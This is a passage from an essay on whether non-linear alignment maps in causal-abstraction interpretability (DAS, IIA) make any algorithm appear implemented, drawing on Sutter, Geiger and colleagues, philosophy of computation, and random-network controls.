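The proof works much like the example, one layer at a time. The map gives every state that can occur a code in which each coordinate alone identifies the state, so the value of any variable can be computed from the one coordinate assigned to it. Such codes exist because the states that can occur are countable and the real numbers are uncountable. A patch mixes coordinates from different codes. If the mixture is not the code of a state that can occur, the inverse map sends it to an unused state from which the network gives the algorithm's answer. There are always enough unused states, because if one state gives an answer without a tie, all states close enough to it give the same answer. The spare coordinates keep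 the values of earlier variables available to later layers.

Sutter and colleagues also prove that even a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second condition, because its layers transform the input without losing the information needed to identify it. The proof assumes unlimited numerical precision, because a single coordinate has to identify the whole input. Precision also mattered in the experiments, where training the maps for the two smallest Pythia models converged only with double-precision numbers and a higher learning rate.

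The untrained models violate the fifth condition. On an ordinary run φ⁻¹ undoes φ, so the map cannot correct a wrong answer. An algorithm that solves the task is therefore not an abstraction of a network that fails at it, under any map. The untrained models still get a perfect IIA because the test patches combine different sentences, and the map can produce a new state for each combination. We can dismiss these models by checking their ordinary accuracy, but that check cannot rule out a false algorithm for a network that does solve the task, which is the case the theorem covers.

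### Networks whose algorithm is known

Sutter and colleagues also repeated the hierarchical equality experiment from the original DAS study. With linear maps, they found the same pattern as in that study, including a sharp fall in IIA by the third layer for the algorithm that computes both equalities. A researcher who used only these maps would have concluded that the two variables are present in some layers and not in others. With a ten-layer reversible map, however, IIA was close to 100% in every layer. On an untrained network, IIA exceeded 80% with the most flexible map they tried in this experiment.

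The algorithm that stores the first object stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem suggests that a suitable map exists. Follow-up experiments suggest that the reversible network's capacity was too limited. When Sutter and colleagues trained it on only 1,000 patches, it reached more than 99% on those same patches, but with 1.28 million patches it never exceeded 55%, even on its training data. The hidden states still contained the information about the first object, since no two of 1.28 million inputs produced the same state, but the equality network had encoded it in tiny differences. In the third layer, the closest states with different values of the two equalities were about 45 times as far apart as the closest states with the same values, compared with about 2 times for the inputs themselves.

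Another task gives the clearest evidence against flexible maps, because it uses networks whose algorithm is known. Let P, Q and R each be true if the two objects in its pair are equal. The network has to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)". One algorithm has the variables "P and Q" and "Q and R", and the other has the variables Q and "P or R". The two algorithms always give the same answer, by the distributive law. Sutter and colleagues trained networks on patches so that the second layer would implement one of the algorithms, then froze the networks and tested for both. The table gives the approximate IIA in percent for the second layer.

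| Variables the network was trained to have | Variables tested | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| "P and Q", "Q and R" | The same | 100 | 100 |
| "P and Q", "Q and R" | Q, "P or R" | 75 | Almost 100 |
| Q, "P or R" | The same | 100 | 100 |
| Q, "P or R" | "P and Q", "Q and R" | 65 | 100 |

The linear map identifies the right algorithm in both networks, and the non-linear map accepts either algorithm in either network.

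Suppose a network is trained to have the variables "P and Q" and "Q and R", and Q is false on two base inputs. P is true on the first, while P and R are both false on the second. Both variables are false on both inputs, so the network's later layers don't need to distinguish the inputs. Under the other algorithm, however, setting Q to true should change the answer for the first input but not for the second. The flexible map can get both right only by extracting from the hidden state whether P was true, then writing a state that leads to the right answer. It uses information that the network does not use, as a probe can, and then does part of the computation itself.

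### Rocks, computers and admissible maps

Philosophers met a similar problem decades earlier. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam and others proposed that a physical system implements a computation if we can map its states to those of the computation so that the transitions match. In 1988 Putnam argued that this definition makes implementation trivial, and John Searle made a similar argument in 1992. A rock passes through a series of physical states. If we label the first "A", the second "B" and the third "A" again, the rock implements a machine that alternates between A and B, and if we choose other labels, it implements a different machine.

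David Chalmers answered in 1996 that a computation's state has components. To implement the computation, a system must have a separate part for each component, and these parts must affect one another as the components do. The mapping must also hold for what the system would have done from other states. Labels for the states a rock happened to pass through don't meet these requirements.

The theorem shows that Chalmers's requirements are not enough if we can define the parts however we like. In the alignments that Sutter and colleagues construct, every variable has its own part, and interventions on the parts have the predicted effects. But the parts are coordinates of φ(h), where φ can be any invertible function.

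In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues respond by defining implementation relative to a class of admissible maps, such as the linear functions or all invertible functions. They are willing to accept even the widest class. An alignment lets a researcher control the network in the algorithm's terms, and on their account of causal explanation, someone interested only in control has no grounds to reject the alignment. They also read the proof as a recipe for obtaining that control. But they hold that a network can implement an algorithm in this minimal sense without the algorithm explaining much.

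The control is real, but we could make the "and" network behave as if it had a variable E only by working out the algorithm's answer for each patch in advance. Sutter and colleagues likewise note that their construction requires perfect information about the hidden states and the network.

Geiger and colleagues use a circuit for hierarchical equality to illustrate the gap between implementing and explaining. The circuit computes B1, whether the first pair is equal, and computes the final answer C directly from all four inputs, without comparing the second pair separately. We can still define B2 as eq(B1, C), which always has the right value, and under this translation the circuit implements the algorithm with three comparisons. But to set B1 while leaving B2 alone, we have to replace the function that computes C. If a child solved the task like this, we might not want to say the child represents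 whether the second pair is equal.

The view of representation that Geiger and colleagues work with cannot exclude such maps. On that view, a state gets its content largely from its causal role, and here the alignment determines that role. If we admit more maps, we also admit more representations, so we cannot use the representations to choose among the maps. An independent theory of content could help, but it would have to rest on more than the effects of interventions.

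We can say that a network misrepresents something only if we prefer a simpler algorithm to one that fits the network better. Suppose a network treats two different objects as equal and answers wrongly. Under the simpler algorithm, it misrepresents them, but an algorithm with an exception for that pair fits the network better and involves no misrepresentation.

Geiger and colleagues propose to judge explanations by how well they generalise and predict, since researchers rarely care only about the inputs they tested. A child who solves the equality task with shapes and faces by making the three comparisons should also solve it with shapes and arrows. If the child fails, the state we called "the second pair is equal" meant at best "the two faces are equal". Similarly, a variable found in a network should still work on new kinds of input, which is unlikely if the map has little to do with how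 the network operates. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on changed versions of a task.

### New sentences and new names

Sutter and colleagues' remarks about generalisation seem to conflict. They call the map in their proof a form of extreme overfitting and stress that the theorem doesn't guarantee anyone can learn such a map from limited data. But they also report that their learned maps work on data not used in training.

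An untrained model could pass the test in the main IOI experiment because the test sentences, though new, could contain names from the training sentences. When an additional experiment used separate sets of names for training and testing, even a complex map failed on the untrained model with 410 million parameters. On the fully trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. In an untrained model, the map probably has to learn what each name does to the hidden state, whereas the trained model represents the order of the names in a way that doesn't depend on which names they are.

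This contrast is good evidence for the proposal to judge maps by generalisation. In their discussion, Sutter and colleagues mention the failure on new names but not the success on the trained model, which makes the case for flexible maps look weaker than it is. Geiger and colleagues understate how easily such maps can be learned. They write that multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them, which is true for the algorithm that stores the first object but not for the IOI algorithm.

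Generalisation to new objects is not enough to choose between algorithms, however. In the equality and distributive-law tasks, every object is a random vector, so the test objects were also new. The untrained equality network still exceeded 80%, and the networks trained on one distributive-law algorithm still passed the test for the other. The test inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs, so a larger change in the inputs might have separated the two algorithms. The Alpaca experiments included such changes, with different price limits or reworded answers.

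### The case for linear maps

Sutter and colleagues call the choice of map the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that a network stores in another form, but if we allow all invertible maps, almost any algorithm passes the test. They see no principled way to weigh a gain in IIA against the extra flexibility needed to get it.

Geiger and colleagues list studies that used linear maps to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, syntax and several other tasks in language models. Such maps can be expected to work because later components can easily read out linear information. The Pythia results also support them, since only the linear score followed the model's progress during training. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that this favours linear representations but say that they cannot justify it formally. However, the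 linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it too may supply part of the solution. Even a linear search can beat chance on a wide enough random network.

Some small networks store variables non-linearly. Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, to repeat what they had read. The networks learned to represent each symbol by the direction of a vector, and the symbol's position by the vector's order of magnitude. If a network stores an A in first position as the vector a, and an A in second position as 0.1a, then it stores the sequence "A A" as 1.1a. Patching along a replaces both symbols, so no linear patch can change only one of them. The evidence is less clear for a small GPT model trained on games of Othello. Researchers found a non-linear representation of the board in it, but later work found a linear one.

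Part of the disagreement about large language models is over what counts as linear. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that these models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A circle lies in a plane, so DAS can replace one day with another by swapping both coordinates of that plane. Geiger and colleagues therefore count the days of the week as a linear feature with several dimensions. As of their 2025 paper, they knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model.

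Adding non-linear functions to DAS improved its results on the benchmark's city task. This gain could be a sign of such a variable, but the added functions may have computed the variable themselves. Tests on new cities and on an untrained copy of the model would help tell these explanations apart.

### Random networks as a control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running every analysis on networks that cannot contain the mechanism in question. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signal appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs.

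The proposed test compares the trained network's score with the scores of B randomised copies:

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

A small p means that a random network would rarely score so high. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a few copies can be informative.

The paper's own experiments apply the test to probes. In BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish any of them from probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. Probes for the locations of places in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters clearly passed in the last layers, although the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance.

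We can apply the same test to the IOI alignments. If the trained model and all 20 untrained copies have an IIA of 100%, then p = 21/21 = 1, and the score is no evidence that training produced the variable. If we test on new names and none of the 20 copies matches the trained model's IIA, then p = 1/21 ≈ 0.048. The control and the new names are therefore more useful together than alone.

Random networks are a weaker control for deciding which algorithm a trained network uses. Both distributive-law algorithms might easily beat a random baseline in a network trained to implement only one of them. A better control is a network trained to implement the rival algorithm. If that network gets the same score, the score isn't evidence for one algorithm over the other. This control takes little compute for small networks, but for a language model it would require retraining the model on patches.

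### Other ways to limit the map

Researchers who study probes had much the same debate about flexibility. They proposed comparing each probe with one trained on arbitrary labels, reporting its accuracy together with its complexity, or counting the bits needed to describe it. Sutter and colleagues note that none of these proposals settled the debate.

Reporting complexity would at least have been informative for Pythia, because the trained model with 410 million parameters needed only one or two reversible layers for a perfect alignment, and the untrained one needed more. But the number of layers is a rough measure of complexity, and we have no way to determine how many percentage points of IIA should offset an extra layer.

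DAS and its non-linear versions fit the map to the algorithm's answers, so a flexible map can learn those answers. In 2026, Joshi and colleagues recommended choosing the map with causal representation learning instead, which looks for assumptions under which data determine the underlying variables. One of their examples, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from pairs of inputs that differ in an unknown number of concepts. Under its assumptions, it recovers the concepts that vary, except for their order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, it cannot separate them.

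A map learned this way is not fitted to a particular algorithm, so a high IIA would be better evidence that the network uses the algorithm's variables. That evidence would still depend on the assumptions behind the map, and Joshi and colleagues leave open whether those assumptions hold for models in use.
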